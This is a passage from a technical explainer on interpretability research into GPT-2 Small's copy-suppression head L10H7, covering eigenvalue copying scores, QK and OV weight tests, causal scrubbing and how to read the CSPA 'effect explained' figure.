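The coefficients $c_t$ are positive and can differ between forms. The two versions differ when a text contains "prisons" and the model is about to predict "prison". Under the first, "prison" should fall by roughly half as much as "prisons" if the vectors are about equally long and their cosine is typical, while under the second it can fall by more. The second version fits better, but it has more free parameters because each source token has several coefficients. It is testable only if a fixed rule determines the members of $F(s)$ before anyone looks at the head's output.

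### The eigenvalue test for copying and anti-copying

Ranking 50,000 diagonal entries is slow if one wants to search many heads for suppression. A quicker option is the eigenvalue-based copying score of Elhage and colleagues, which gives a single number per head. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the scale factor. For an OV table, an eigenvector is a weighted mixture of tokens. With a positive eigenvalue, attending to the mixture raises the logits of the same mixture, as copying would, and with a negative eigenvalue it lowers them. The test adds up the eigenvalues and divides by their total magnitude:

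$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

The score is 1 if all the nonzero eigenvalues are positive and −1 if all are negative. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel in the sum. A random matrix should score close to 0. Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were clearly copying by this measure. The test takes little compute because the OV table has at most 64 nonzero eigenvalues, and multiplying its factors in a different order gives a 64-by-64 matrix with the same nonzero eigenvalues.

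The sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the diagonal entries, which links this test to the interpretation of $M$ above. In the toy model, the eigenvalues are −3, −1 and 0 and the diagonal entries are −1, −1 and −2, so both add up to −4. The score is −1, which means perfect anti-copying.

This link is also the test's main weakness, since a sum can hide exceptions. The warning that Elhage and colleagues gave about copying matrices applies to suppression too, as a two-token example shows:

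$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 6 \\ -1 & -4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are −1 and −2, so the score is again −1. But attending to the first token raises its own logit by 1 and lowers the other token's by 1, which is copying. This can happen because the eigenvectors of such a matrix need not be at right angles. A rank test on each column would detect this exception.

*An induction head in disguise*, a post about a small character-level model trained on texts by Nietzsche, describes a milder case in a real model. One head had a copying score of 0.615, while the next highest score was 0.35. This head raised the logits of most characters it attended to, but lowered the logit of the closing bracket. The eigenvectors did not help to find this exception because differences in the lengths of the embedding and unembedding vectors dominated them, so the post used the diagonal instead.

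Researchers also apply the score to QK circuits, where it concerns which tokens the head attends to. A negative score there does not imply that the head lowers any token's logit. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) reports a score of −0.65 for one head's QK circuit, although it describes the score as a fraction of positive eigenvalues, which cannot be negative.

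Counting negative eigenvalues can mislead even more. One researcher took the symmetric part of a GPT-2 head's QK matrix, which is the average of the matrix and its transpose, and noticed that 33 of its 64 largest eigenvalues were negative. The researcher suggested that this explained the head's "self-suppressing" behavior. But O'Desky (2026) proved in *On Attention Heads and Bilinear Forms* that exactly half of the symmetric part's nonzero eigenvalues are negative for almost any choice of query and key matrices, and found the same split in all 9,512 heads of 14 models. The count therefore can't distinguish a head that suppresses from one that copies. The same algebra applies to a symmetrised OV matrix. The test of Elhage and colleagues avoids the problem because it uses the matrix without symmetrising it and weights eigenvalues by their size.

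A strongly negative score is still a useful reason to examine a head more closely. Elhelo and Geva, using another weights-only method, also classify both of GPT-2 Small's negative name movers as suppressing names. But a negative score doesn't show that a head subtracts the directions of individual tokens. McDougall and colleagues repeatedly found heads with mostly negative OV eigenvalues in larger models such as Llama, but when they projected the heads' outputs onto unembedding directions, none gave results as clean as L10H7's.

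## How the head chooses where to attend

The OV circuit determines what L10H7 writes once it attends to a token. Copy suppression also requires the head to attend to the right token, so the QK circuit must make its attention depend on what the model is about to predict.

### The QK test

McDougall and colleagues tested this with a second token table:

$$N = W_U\, W_Q^{T} W_K\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

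Each row of $N$ corresponds to a predicted token $t$ and each column to a source token $s$. Each entry is the pre-softmax attention score the head would give $s$ if the residual stream at the destination contained only the unembedding direction $u_t$. The source side uses the effective embedding, as in the OV test. Under copy suppression, the head should attend most to the earlier occurrence of the predicted token, so the largest entry in each row should be on the diagonal.

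The diagonal entry was the largest for 95.72% of the tokens in the vocabulary. By chance, this would happen for about one token in 50,000. McDougall and colleagues rescaled all the query and key inputs to the same length to imitate layer normalisation. They also left out the constants that the head adds to its queries and keys, but leaving them out made almost no difference. Other kinds of heads gave very different results. For the name movers, the median rank of the diagonal entry was never better than 561, whichever vectors served as queries and keys.

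A perfect version of this circuit would have a simple interpretation. Suppose that $W_Q^{T} W_K$ turned the effective embedding $e_s$ of every token into a fixed multiple of its unembedding direction, $k\,u_s$. For a residual stream vector $x$ at the destination, the attention score would be

$$x \cdot k\,u_s = k\,(x \cdot u_s)$$

Apart from layer normalisation, $x \cdot u_s$ is the logit lens's logit for $s$, so the head would rank the words in the text by how strongly the model currently predicts each one.

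The ranks in $N$ don't determine how much attention a word receives, because the softmax depends on the gaps between scores. Franco and Crovella (2024) note in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* that heads normally put their weight on the first token of the text when there is nothing useful to change. If "love" scored 3 points lower than that first token, it would get at most about 5% of the attention, even if it scored higher than every other word. The 95.72% figure supports the claim about which word the head picks out, but it doesn't show when the head becomes active.

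### Ruling out simple matching

GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, which makes the result harder to interpret. The unembedding direction of "love" is also its original embedding, and its effective embedding might still resemble it. If so, a head that gave high scores to any pair of similar vectors could put the largest entries on the diagonal without specifically matching predictions to earlier words.

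McDougall and colleagues therefore repeated the test with effective embeddings on both sides. A head that matches similar vectors should do even better there, because the query and the correct key are now identical. The three-token toy model from the OV analysis shows the difference. Its unembedding direction for "love" is $(1, 0)$ and its effective embedding is $(0, 1)$. The table compares a QK circuit that swaps the two numbers, as copy suppression would need, with one that leaves them alone and so matches similar vectors:

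| QK circuit | Query for "love" | Score on "love" | Score on "war" | Score on "fair" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps the numbers | Unembedding direction | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Swaps the numbers | Effective embedding | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Matches similar vectors | Unembedding direction | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Matches similar vectors | Effective embedding | 1 | 0 | −1 |

L10H7 behaves like the circuit that swaps. The paper describes the diagonal ranks in the baseline as "much smaller", which must mean further from first place for the argument to work, although it could also be read as closer. The first reading also fits the paper's results for duplicate token heads, which attend to earlier copies of the current token. Their ranks are "much higher" with effective embeddings on both sides, as expected of heads that match.

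Even with the baseline, the weights alone can't show what a query made from $u_t$ represents. Because the two matrices are shared, it could represent the model's prediction of $t$, or the original embedding of $t$, still in the residual stream because $t$ is the current token. In the second case, L10H7 would attend to earlier copies of the current word, whatever the model was predicting. This is less likely because the model's loss falls slightly without the original embedding, as found earlier, and because the head usually attends to words that the model is predicting in the examples from web text.

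### How the keys differ on real text

The QK test replaces the head's inputs with two clean vectors. On real text, the vector at "love" also contains what ten layers have added. McDougall and colleagues measured how much this matters on the 5% of completions where L10H7 was most useful. For each completion, they took the two tokens that received the most attention, ignoring the marker at the start of the text. They then kept only the part of each token's key input along its effective embedding and recomputed the attention.

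The median change in attention was −0.09, and attention fell by 0.19 or more for a quarter of the tokens. The average attention on these tokens was 0.21, so the effective embedding leaves out a substantial part of what makes the head attend to them.

They also tried a richer approximation, which they call the context-free residual state. They computed it by running the model with each token able to attend only to itself and the start marker. The resulting vector includes everything that the layers before L10H7 compute about the word without its context. With this as the key input, the median change was −0.06. Later processing of the word itself therefore seems to explain about a third of the gap, and context may explain much of the rest.

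These figures probably make the approximations look somewhat worse than they are. McDougall and colleagues chose the tokens that the real head attended to most, so even random errors in the keys would tend to lower the attention on them. A fairer estimate would also include tokens that the head ignored, some of which might have gained attention.

### The query outside the unembedding direction

The query side has a larger gap. For a source token $t$ with unembedding direction $u_t$, one can split the vector at the destination into a part along $u_t$ and a perpendicular remainder, $x_\perp$. If $k$ is the vector at the source, the attention score splits in the same way:

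$$x^{T} W_Q^{T} W_K\, k = \frac{x \cdot u_t}{|u_t|^2}\; u_t^{T} W_Q^{T} W_K\, k \;+\; x_\perp^{T} W_Q^{T} W_K\, k$$

The first term is proportional to the current logit of $t$, so it corresponds to the idea that the head attends to whatever the model predicts. That idea is not the whole mechanism, because the second term also contributes substantially to the score in many cases. When McDougall and colleagues kept only the part along $u_t$, using the same kind of sample as in the key experiment, attention on the source token fell sharply in many cases.

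McDougall and colleagues write in the post accompanying the paper that they had long believed the unembedding direction was the main query input, because every experiment they had run was consistent with that. The projection experiment changed their minds. Its result doesn't conflict with the QK test, which shows that a pure unembedding direction, put into the query at full length, selects the right word. In a real residual stream, that direction is only one part of a much larger vector, and the head also responds to other parts.

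One possible explanation is that L10H7 sometimes attends to words for reasons unrelated to predictions. To test this, McDougall and colleagues ran the opposite experiment, keeping only the perpendicular part, and compared the two changes for each token. If the explanation were right, attention to the tokens involved should fall sharply when only the unembedding part remained and persist when only the perpendicular part did. Few tokens showed this pattern. Instead, the two changes were correlated, and the perpendicular part seemed to matter more where the unembedding part did.

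The head's attention can be studied more closely in the IOI task because the components that drive the prediction are known. In the sentence about John and Mary, L10H7 attends more to "John" than to the first "Mary". McDougall and colleagues divided the difference between its attention scores on the two names among the components that had written to the query and key inputs. The largest contributions came from two name movers, L9H6 and L9H9, on the query side and from the first MLP on the key side, as expected if the head does copy suppression. But when they split each name mover's contribution into a part along the unembedding direction of "John" and a part perpendicular to it, the perpendicular part was slightly more important.

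The unembedding direction still has a causal effect. In another experiment, they added scaled copies of L9H9's output to the vector from which the negative heads compute their queries, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The attention scores on "John" rose with the amount added. Adding only the part along the unembedding direction of "John" also raised the scores, as did adding only the remainder. L9H9 thus appears to write two signals that raise the negative heads' attention scores on "John", only one of which is visible as a higher logit for "John".

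McDougall and colleagues say they do not know what the perpendicular part represents. It could hold a second copy of the predicted word's identity, perhaps as earlier layers store it before the model turns it into a logit. It could also hold the kind of word the model is predicting, such as a name. The answer affects predictions about new text, because if the perpendicular part can vary independently of how strongly the model predicts a word, the head may ignore a word that the model strongly predicts or attend to one that it hardly predicts.

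### Predicting attention from the unembedding alone

The most demanding test of the attention rule replaces the head's attention pattern with a predicted one. McDougall and colleagues recomputed the score on each earlier token $t$ using only the part of the residual stream along $u_t$, and left the OV circuit unchanged. They then used KL divergence to measure how much of the head's effect on the model's predictions survived. A score of 100% would mean that the predictions were identical to the originals, and 0% that the replacement was no better than mean ablation.

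The simple rule recovered only 25%. Its worst failures often involved proper nouns and similar words. The real head gave its highest attention to a capitalised word nine times as often as the simplified one did. McDougall and colleagues then made two changes to the rule:

- **Related forms:** They used all the unembedding directions of related word forms, such as "prison" and "prisons", instead of the single direction $u_t$. This follows their finding that the head also suppresses related forms of the attended word.
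- **Fitted constants:** For every token in the vocabulary, they fitted a scale $a_t$ and a bias $b_t$ and replaced the score $s_t$ with $a_t s_t + b_t$. The scale lets the head respond more strongly to predictions of some words than of others, and the bias makes some words more attractive whatever the prediction.

The revised rule recovered 61%. McDougall and colleagues didn't fit the constants on the data used for the final evaluation, so this is a held-out result, which is important for a rule with about 100,000 fitted numbers. They don't report how much each change contributed to the improvement. If much of it came from including related forms, then part of the perpendicular component is the unembedding directions of those forms, such as "prison" when the head attends to "prisons". If much of it came from the constants, the result mainly shows that L10H7 favours certain words, and a table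 of favoured words explains less than a mechanism would.

McDougall and colleagues also examined the remaining errors. In 57 of 6,000 cases, the KL divergence from the original model was at least 0.1, and in 39 of those 57 the real head had attended most to a capitalised word. They took this as a sign that the rule misses cases of copy suppression, and not that the head was doing something else. However, they compared the 39 out of 57 with how common capitalised words are in ordinary text. A more relevant comparison would be with other cases where L10H7 has a large effect, since its typical targets include names like "Adobe" and "Beijing". Large errors are only possible in those cases, so most of them might involve capitalised words even if the rule handled those words as well as any others. In the same appendix, they write that the 61% result "clearly shows that L10H7 has other important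 functions", which is hard to reconcile with their reading of the errors.

The 61% is not directly comparable with the 76.9% from replacing the head with its description. The replacement test uses the real attention weights and simplifies what the head writes, whereas the 61% comes from predicting the attention and keeping the real output. A complete rule, from the residual stream to the change in logits, would have to simplify both and would probably score lower than 61%.

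### Ways to study the unknown part

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, write that researchers still lack tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token. Their method divides the space shared by queries and keys into a few low-dimensional, interpretable parts. The attention score is high when a query feature and a key feature align in one of these parts. For L10H7, McDougall and colleagues suggest sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to express a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few features.

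Franco and Crovella developed another method, which they tested on GPT-2 Small and the IOI task. It uses the singular value decomposition of a head's QK matrix, which writes the attention score as a sum of 64 terms:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\,(x_i \cdot a_k)(b_k \cdot x_j)$$

Each term multiplies how far the destination vector $x_i$ points along one direction, $a_k$, by how far the source vector $x_j$ points along a partner direction, $b_k$, and by a fixed strength $\sigma_k$. For each pair of tokens, the method discards the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less and keeps the rest. Usually no more than 20 terms remained, and often only two or three. The remaining directions show which parts of the residual stream produced the score, and comparing them with the outputs of earlier heads shows where each part came from.

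For L10H7, this could reveal which query directions matter besides the unembedding of the predicted word, and whether they are the same for "John" and "Beijing". But Franco and Crovella only analyse cases where a head puts more than half its attention on one source token. L10H7 often spreads its attention more widely, averaging 0.21 on its top two tokens even where it is most useful, so their threshold would exclude much of what it does on ordinary text.

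### L1H5 and suppression within attention

Another GPT-2 Small head, L1H5, suppresses a word's attention to itself. The researcher whose eigenvalue count O'Desky corrected was studying this head, which attends to words in the same category as the current word. For example, "cat" attends to "dog" and "horse", and "red" attends to "blue" and "green". But a word hardly attends to itself or to its earlier copies, and when the text has no other word from its category, it attends to the start marker. This attention pattern doesn't show how L1H5 affects logits. L10H7, by contrast, attends strongly to a word and then lowers its logit.

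To measure the pattern, the researcher shuffled words from several categories into one prompt and marked where each word should attend under the rule. The score was the average negative logarithm of the share of attention on the marked words, and L1H5 did far better than any other head. Mean-ablating the components before L1H5 showed that its behavior depended on the token embeddings and the first MLP, but hardly on word order or the previous layer's attention heads. The researcher could therefore compute the head's attention scores for every pair of tokens directly from the weights. The highest-scoring tokens for "red" were forms of colour words other than "red".

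The proposed mechanism starts from the symmetric part $S$ of the QK matrix. The rest of the matrix always contributes zero when a vector attends to itself, and the symmetric part reproduced the pattern on its own. If $p_i$ are the eigenvectors of $S$ and $\lambda_i$ its eigenvalues, the score between two token vectors $x$ and $y$ is

$$x^{T} S\, y = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(p_i \cdot x)(p_i \cdot y)$$

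When $x$ and $y$ are the same word, each product is a square, so every negative eigenvalue lowers the score. When they are different words, a product can be negative, and a negative eigenvalue then raises the score. Features shared by a category can therefore make words attend to each other, while features specific to each word can keep it from attending to itself.

In the steering test, the researcher multiplied all the negative eigenvalues by a number $\alpha$ and recomputed the scores. An invented example with two eigenvectors shows what this does. The eigenvalues are 1 and −0.5, and the words are "red" $(1, 1)$, "blue" $(1, -1)$ and "cat" $(0, 1)$:

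| $\alpha$ | "red" to "red" | "red" to "blue" | "red" to "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The real head followed the same pattern. With $\alpha$ at 1.1, words attended to themselves even less, while at 0 and −0.5 their scores on themselves rose. In all three cases, words from the same category still attended to each other.

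The rise in self-attention scores is weaker evidence than it seems, because it follows from the algebra. In any head, a negative eigenvalue can only lower a word's score on itself, so shrinking the eigenvalue toward zero can only raise that score or leave it unchanged. Negative eigenvalues are also not special to L1H5. O'Desky found the same even split between positive and negative eigenvalues in every head of GPT-2 Small, and classified 29% of those heads as ones where the negative eigenvalues clearly outweigh the positive ones.

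L1H5 may differ from other heads in how its eigenvectors line up with the tokens, with the negative directions separating "red" from "blue" and the positive ones grouping them together. The categories survive steering, which is better evidence for this because the algebra doesn't guarantee it. But the test only recomputed the table of scores from the weights. Putting the altered matrix back into the model and measuring attention on new text would show whether the same change occurs when the head is running.

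## Replacing the head with its description and scoring the result

The OV and QK tests examine the two halves of L10H7 separately, and most of their evidence comes from the weights. To test both halves together on ordinary text, McDougall and colleagues replaced the head in the running model with their description of it. They deleted everything L10H7 does except copy suppression and measured how much of its effect on the predictions remained. The predictions should hardly change if the description covers everything that matters, and the result should be no better than removing the head if it misses everything.

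### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso et al., 2022) had already described a general method of this kind. The method starts from a hypothesis about which parts of a model compute which quantities. If the hypothesis is right, certain changes inside the model should make no difference, and the method makes all of those changes at once.

In the paper's example, a model receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second, and part D combines the two answers. On the input (5, 6, 7), one can replace A's output with its output on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both. If the hypothesis leaves a part out, one can replace that part's output with its output on any other input. The algorithm works back from the model's output to its inputs and picks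 each replacement at random from those the hypothesis allows. The closer the average loss stays to its original value, the better the hypothesis scores.

A companion post, *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, applies the method to a two-layer model without MLPs. On text chosen to suit induction, the model's loss was 0.160. It rose to 0.213 when the induction heads received an unrelated text. The usual account of induction makes a separate claim about the inputs to the head's queries, keys and values, and the post reports how much of the 0.053 gap each claim recovers:

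| Claim | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Queries depend only on the current token's embedding | 51% |
| Keys depend only on the preceding token, through one earlier head | 79% |
| Values depend only on the attended token's embedding | 90% |
| All three together | 35% |

A refined hypothesis, which let the queries and keys depend on the last three tokens and on more of the first layer, recovered 86%. An intermediate version had recovered 91%, but it left several first-layer heads untouched and so was less specific about how they work. Such a score means little unless it is reported with how much the hypothesis discarded, because the hypothesis "the head does whatever it does" would always score 100%.

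Causal scrubbing tests whether a hypothesis includes all the information a behavior depends on, from input to output. The test of L10H7 is narrower and measures how much of a single head's output can be removed. Causal scrubbing would also be awkward to apply to copy suppression, because it only swaps outputs between inputs that agree exactly on the quantity in question. How strongly the model predicts "love" is continuous, so two positions in a dataset will almost never match on it.

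The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* offers two ways to handle such cases. One is to split a component's output into the part that lies in a chosen subspace and a remainder, and to claim that only the first part matters. The other is to write a formula that predicts the output from the input, and to claim that the formula's errors don't matter. The test of L10H7 resembles the first. The second would require a formula for how strongly L10H7 acts, which nobody has.

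### The steps of the ablation

McDougall and colleagues call their test copy suppression-preserving ablation, or CSPA. It uses the fact that a head's output is a sum with one vector for each source position. The vector that L10H7 moves from position $j$ to position $i$ is

$$r_{ij} = A_{ij}\,W_O W_V\,x_j$$

CSPA changes these vectors in three steps:

1. **Split by source.** Write the head's output at the destination as the sum of the vectors $r_{ij}$.
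2. **Restrict the OV circuit.** From each vector, keep only the part along the unembedding direction of the source token, and keep it only if it is negative.
3. **Restrict the QK circuit.** Use the logit lens to rank the source tokens by how strongly the model predicts them at the destination. Keep the top 5% and mean-ablate the vectors from all the others.

If $K_i$ is the set of sources that pass the third step and $u_j$ is the unembedding direction of the token at position $j$, the new output is

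$$h_i^{\text{CSPA}} = m_i + \sum_{j \in K_i} \min\!\left(0,\ \frac{r_{ij}\cdot u_j}{|u_j|^2}\right) u_j$$

where $m_i$ stands for the averages that fill in for the deleted parts.

As an example with invented numbers, take a passage of 40 tokens that ends in "All's fair in love and". The top 5% is two tokens, and suppose that they are "love" and "the":

| Source token | Predicted probability | Part along its own direction | What CSPA keeps |
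|---|---|---|---|
| "love" | 40% | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| "the" | 5% | +0.1 | Nothing, because the part is positive |
| "fair" | 0.1% | −0.2 | Nothing, because "fair" is outside the top 5% |

In this example, CSPA reduces the head's entire output at "and" to a single number times a single direction. The third step is looser on longer texts. With 1,000 earlier tokens, 50 pass, and many of these may have almost no chance of coming next.

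The description doesn't supply all of the ingredients. CSPA takes several of them from the real head:

| Ingredient | Where CSPA gets it |
|---|---|
| Which sources can contribute | The description |
| How much attention each source receives | The real head |
| The direction of what the head writes | The description |
| The sign | The description |
| The size | The real head |

CSPA therefore doesn't predict how strongly L10H7 fires. If the real head puts 0.8 of its attention on "love", so does the restricted one. Someone with only the description would know that the change at "and" should point away from "love", but would have to run the real head to find how large the change is. When McDougall and colleagues instead predicted the attention from the unembedding directions, their rules recovered 25% and 61% of the head's effect.

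### The score

To turn the comparison into a number, McDougall and colleagues use two KL divergences from the original model's predictions. $D_{\text{CSPA}}$ is the divergence when the restricted head replaces the real one. $D_{\text{MA}}$ is the divergence when they mean-ablate the head's direct effect. They average each over OpenWebText and define the effect explained as

$$1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{CSPA}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{MA}}}$$

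As in the attention tests, identical predictions score 100% and a result equal to mean ablation scores 0%. The score is negative if the restricted head does worse than mean ablation.

The first row of the next table reuses the invented case in which the model without the head gives "love" 40% and the real head lowers its logit by 1. If the restricted head lowers it by 0.8, mean ablation gives a divergence of 0.095 and CSPA gives 0.003. The divergences in the other two rows are simply invented:

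| Completion | $D_{\text{MA}}$ | $D_{\text{CSPA}}$ | Score on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| "love and …" | 0.095 | 0.003 | 97% |
| Second completion | 0.020 | 0.015 | 25% |
| Third completion | 0.005 | 0.006 | −20% |
| Average | 0.040 | 0.008 | 80% |

The overall score is 80%, although the three separate scores average only 34%. Because the formula divides one average by another, completions where the head has a large effect count much more than the rest. This is reasonable for a head that does little most of the time, but it means a description can score high even if it describes the head poorly on most completions.

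The first row shows something else. The restricted head misses a fifth of the change in the logit of "love" but still scores 97%. For small changes, KL divergence is approximately half the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the model's probabilities:

$$D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi') \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi}(z' - z)$$

The score's shortfall from 100% grows with the square of the error, so an error a fifth as large as the head's effect lowers the score by only about 4 percentage points. The share of the effect explained is best read like the share of variance explained in statistics. A score of 75% would mean the typical error is about half as large as the head's effect.

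### How much copy suppression explains

McDougall and colleagues also applied the two restrictions separately:

| Restriction | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| QK only | 95.2% |
| OV only | 81.1% |
| Both (CSPA) | 76.9% |
| Both, on the 1% of completions where mean ablation changes the predictions most | 88.1% |

The separate losses of 4.8 and 18.9 percentage points add up to 23.7, close to the combined loss of 23.1, so the two restrictions remove mostly different things. In the induction study, the separate losses add up to 80 points but the combined loss is only 65, so the claims about queries, keys and values partly failed for the same reasons.

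The OV restriction lowers the score about four times as much as the QK restriction. One likely reason is that it allows only one direction for each source token. When L10H7 attends to "prisons" and suppresses "prison", CSPA keeps only the part of that suppression that lies along the direction of "prisons". Including related word forms in the projection would show how much of the 18.9-point loss comes from this limit. The OV restriction also deletes any positive contributions, which copy suppression doesn't predict.

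The 95.2% is weaker evidence for the claim about attention than it seems, even though 5% of the sources carry nearly all of the head's effect. Heads often concentrate their attention on a few tokens, so many sources contribute little anyway. KL divergence also gives little weight to changes in unlikely tokens, which are the ones the filter tends to drop. The paper gives no scores for stricter cut-offs, such as the top 1%, or for an equally large set of sources chosen at random.

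For the last row of the table, McDougall and colleagues sorted all completions by the effect of mean ablation and divided them into 100 groups. CSPA does better in the groups where the head matters more, which suggests that the description fits the head best when its effect is strongest. Part of this pattern could come from the sorting, since choosing completions with a large $D_{\text{MA}}$ makes the denominator large without doing the same for the numerator. A description whose errors were unrelated to the size of the head's effect would also score best in the top group.

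If the main result is read as variance explained, 76.9% is explained and 23.1% is not. The square root of 0.231 is 0.48, so the typical error in the logits is about 48% as large as the head's typical effect, which is a larger error than 76.9% suggests. This estimate assumes that the changes are small and gives extra weight to tokens that the model considers likely, but it is more useful than the 76.9% figure for deciding whether to use the description to predict logits.

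### Why the score falls to 45% on another metric

KL divergence doesn't distinguish changes that improve the predictions from changes that make them worse, so McDougall and colleagues also scored CSPA by the change in loss. CSPA recovers 82% of the effect when they average the changes with their signs, which lets increases and decreases cancel, but only 45% when they average the absolute values.

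Two completions with invented numbers show how the measures can disagree so much. The head helps on one completion and hurts on the other:

| | Change in loss under mean ablation | Change in loss under CSPA | Effect recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head helps | +0.50 | +0.25 | 50% |
| Head hurts | −0.40 | −0.23 | 43% |
| Average with signs | +0.05 | +0.01 | 80% |
| Average size | 0.45 | 0.24 | 47% |

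The restricted head captures only about half of what the head does on each completion, but its errors have opposite signs and nearly cancel in the signed average. Cancellation is a serious possibility for L10H7 because the head harms almost as many completions as it helps. The 82% means that copy suppression accounts for most of the head's average benefit to the model, but the 45% means that the description is much worse at reproducing the head's effect on individual completions.

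McDougall and colleagues give two reasons for the low figure. One is that the filter in the third step deletes some effects that matter for the loss but not for KL divergence. Suppose the model gives the actual next token a probability of only 0.1%, and L10H7 has lowered that token's logit by 1. Removing the head would reduce the loss at that position by about 1.0, but the KL divergence would be only 0.0007. CSPA is likely to drop this suppression because the token was not strongly predicted. In their plot of individual completions, large changes in loss with almost no KL divergence were more common than the reverse.

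The other reason is that the head has little effect on a large number of completions. These completions add almost nothing to an average of KL divergences but more to an average of absolute changes in loss. In the 1% of completions with the most extreme changes in loss, CSPA recovered 73.3% of the absolute change.

Much of the gap between 76.9% and 45% may come from how the two measures scale. KL divergence grows with the square of the error, while the absolute change in loss grows in proportion to it. If the typical error is 48% as large as the effect, a proportional measure should give a score of about 52%, which covers most of the drop to 45%. This estimate is rough because it assumes small changes and a model whose probabilities match how often tokens occur, but it suggests that the two scores are largely consistent and that neither is the "true" share of the head's behavior.

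Researchers disagree about which measure to use. McDougall and colleagues prefer KL divergence because a value of zero means the predictions are identical. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* recommends average loss because a model's behavior can be partly noise. Matching the full distribution would require explaining that noise too, so even a randomly initialized model would need an explanation.

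Average loss is a poor metric for testing a suppression head, though. Redwood Research itself uses the negative name movers to illustrate how causal scrubbing can accept an incomplete hypothesis. If a hypothesis explains a model's success on the IOI task by the name movers alone, scrubbing away the heads that push against the right answer improves the model's performance. That improvement can offset the harm from anything else the hypothesis misses. A metric that counts changes in either direction would register the missing heads as an error.

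### Scores for other heads

If the score measures copy suppression, it should be low for heads that don't do it. McDougall and colleagues ran the same test on every head in layers 9 to 11 of GPT-2 Small. L10H7 had the highest score, but many heads that aren't suppression heads scored over 50%. The researchers also tried a version of the test that keeps positive components as well as negative ones.

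This is the most serious problem with the 76.9%. A name mover writes in the opposite direction from L10H7, so a description of L10H7 should explain almost nothing about a name mover. If unrelated heads can score over 50%, at least some of the score comes from features that many heads share, such as having most of their effect on tokens that already have a high probability. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge the problem and describe their later test, which predicts attention from the unembedding directions, as more destructive.

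If a typical unrelated head scored 50%, L10H7 would have covered 26.9 of the remaining 50 points, or about 54% of the distance from an unrelated head to a perfect description. This is a rough illustration, not an estimate of the true share, because "over 50%" doesn't give the typical score and heads differ in how concentrated their effects are. But 50% is a better baseline than zero for judging how much evidence the score provides about copy suppression in particular.

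Two controls that use L10H7 itself would be more informative, but the paper reports neither. The first would keep the head's real attention and project each vector onto the unembedding direction of some other token. The second would keep a random 5% of the sources. If either version scored 50%, that much of the score would come from the method rather than from the accuracy of the description. If both scored near zero, the high scores of other heads would be less worrying.

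### The choice of baseline

The score also depends on what mean ablation does to the model, since that defines 0%. If L10H7 has a constant effect at every position, mean ablation preserves it, so the score doesn't measure it. The baseline also covers only the direct path, so the score leaves out anything L10H7 does by changing the inputs of later components, including its influence on L11H10.

Other studies have found that the choice of replacement can change results considerably. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) repeats the test of the IOI circuit with different kinds of ablation. Replacing outputs with those from other sentences gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, and averaging over more sentences raised the score. The version of the test that best matched the original hypothesis had a median score well over 100%, so the score cannot be interpreted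 as a proportion.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports a similar problem with a search for backup heads, which take over when other heads stop working. The search ranked GPT-2 Small's heads by the effect of ablating each one alone. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the ranking scored 0.603 when ablation replaced a head's output with zero and 0.753 when it used the mean. Zero has no special status for a model, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, so there is no reason to expect it to be neutral.

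Replacing a head's output with its mean may give later layers a value the head never produces, which can affect them unpredictably. It also removes variation that those layers may rely on. Redwood Research prefers to use the head's output on a randomly chosen input, which has all the usual properties of the head's outputs except a connection to the current text. These objections to the mean are weaker for CSPA than for most experiments because CSPA alters only the direct path, so no later head or MLP receives the averaged output.

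A random replacement would remove the suppression that belongs at the current position and add suppression from somewhere else, so the baseline would probably do more damage. That alone would raise the score for L10H7. But CSPA also substitutes averages for the parts it deletes, and using random replacements there would increase its errors too, so the score could rise or fall overall.

In *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish total ablation, where the replacement carries no information about the input, from partial ablation, where it may carry some. Mean ablation is total and CSPA is partial, so the score compares a head that transmits a little selected information with one that transmits none. Li and Janson argue that the right replacement for a total ablation is the one that leaves the model with the best performance, because with a worse one the measured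 effect includes harm from a badly chosen value as well as the loss of information. The mean may not be the best replacement, and McDougall and colleagues don't report how far it falls short for L10H7.

### What "explains 76.9%" means

Averaged over web text, cutting L10H7 down to its copy suppression changes the model's predictions 76.9% less, as measured by KL divergence, than mean-ablating the head's direct effect does. This figure is a reduction in divergence, not the share of completions on which the head does copy suppression. It also isn't a share of the head's benefit, which is closer to the 82% for average loss. In the post that accompanies the paper, McDougall and colleagues call the figure "performance recovery" and apply it to L11H10 as well, but the paper's score measures agreement with the original predictions and is for L10H7 alone.

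The score also doesn't measure how strong or important the head is. If L10H7 wrote exactly the same vectors at half the size, both divergences would fall to about a quarter of their original values, and the score would hardly change. Of the five parts of a precise statement, CSPA supports the claims about direction and sign and quantifies the error, but it doesn't establish the size. It tests only half of the attention condition, because it limits which sources the head can use but doesn't predict how much the head uses each one.

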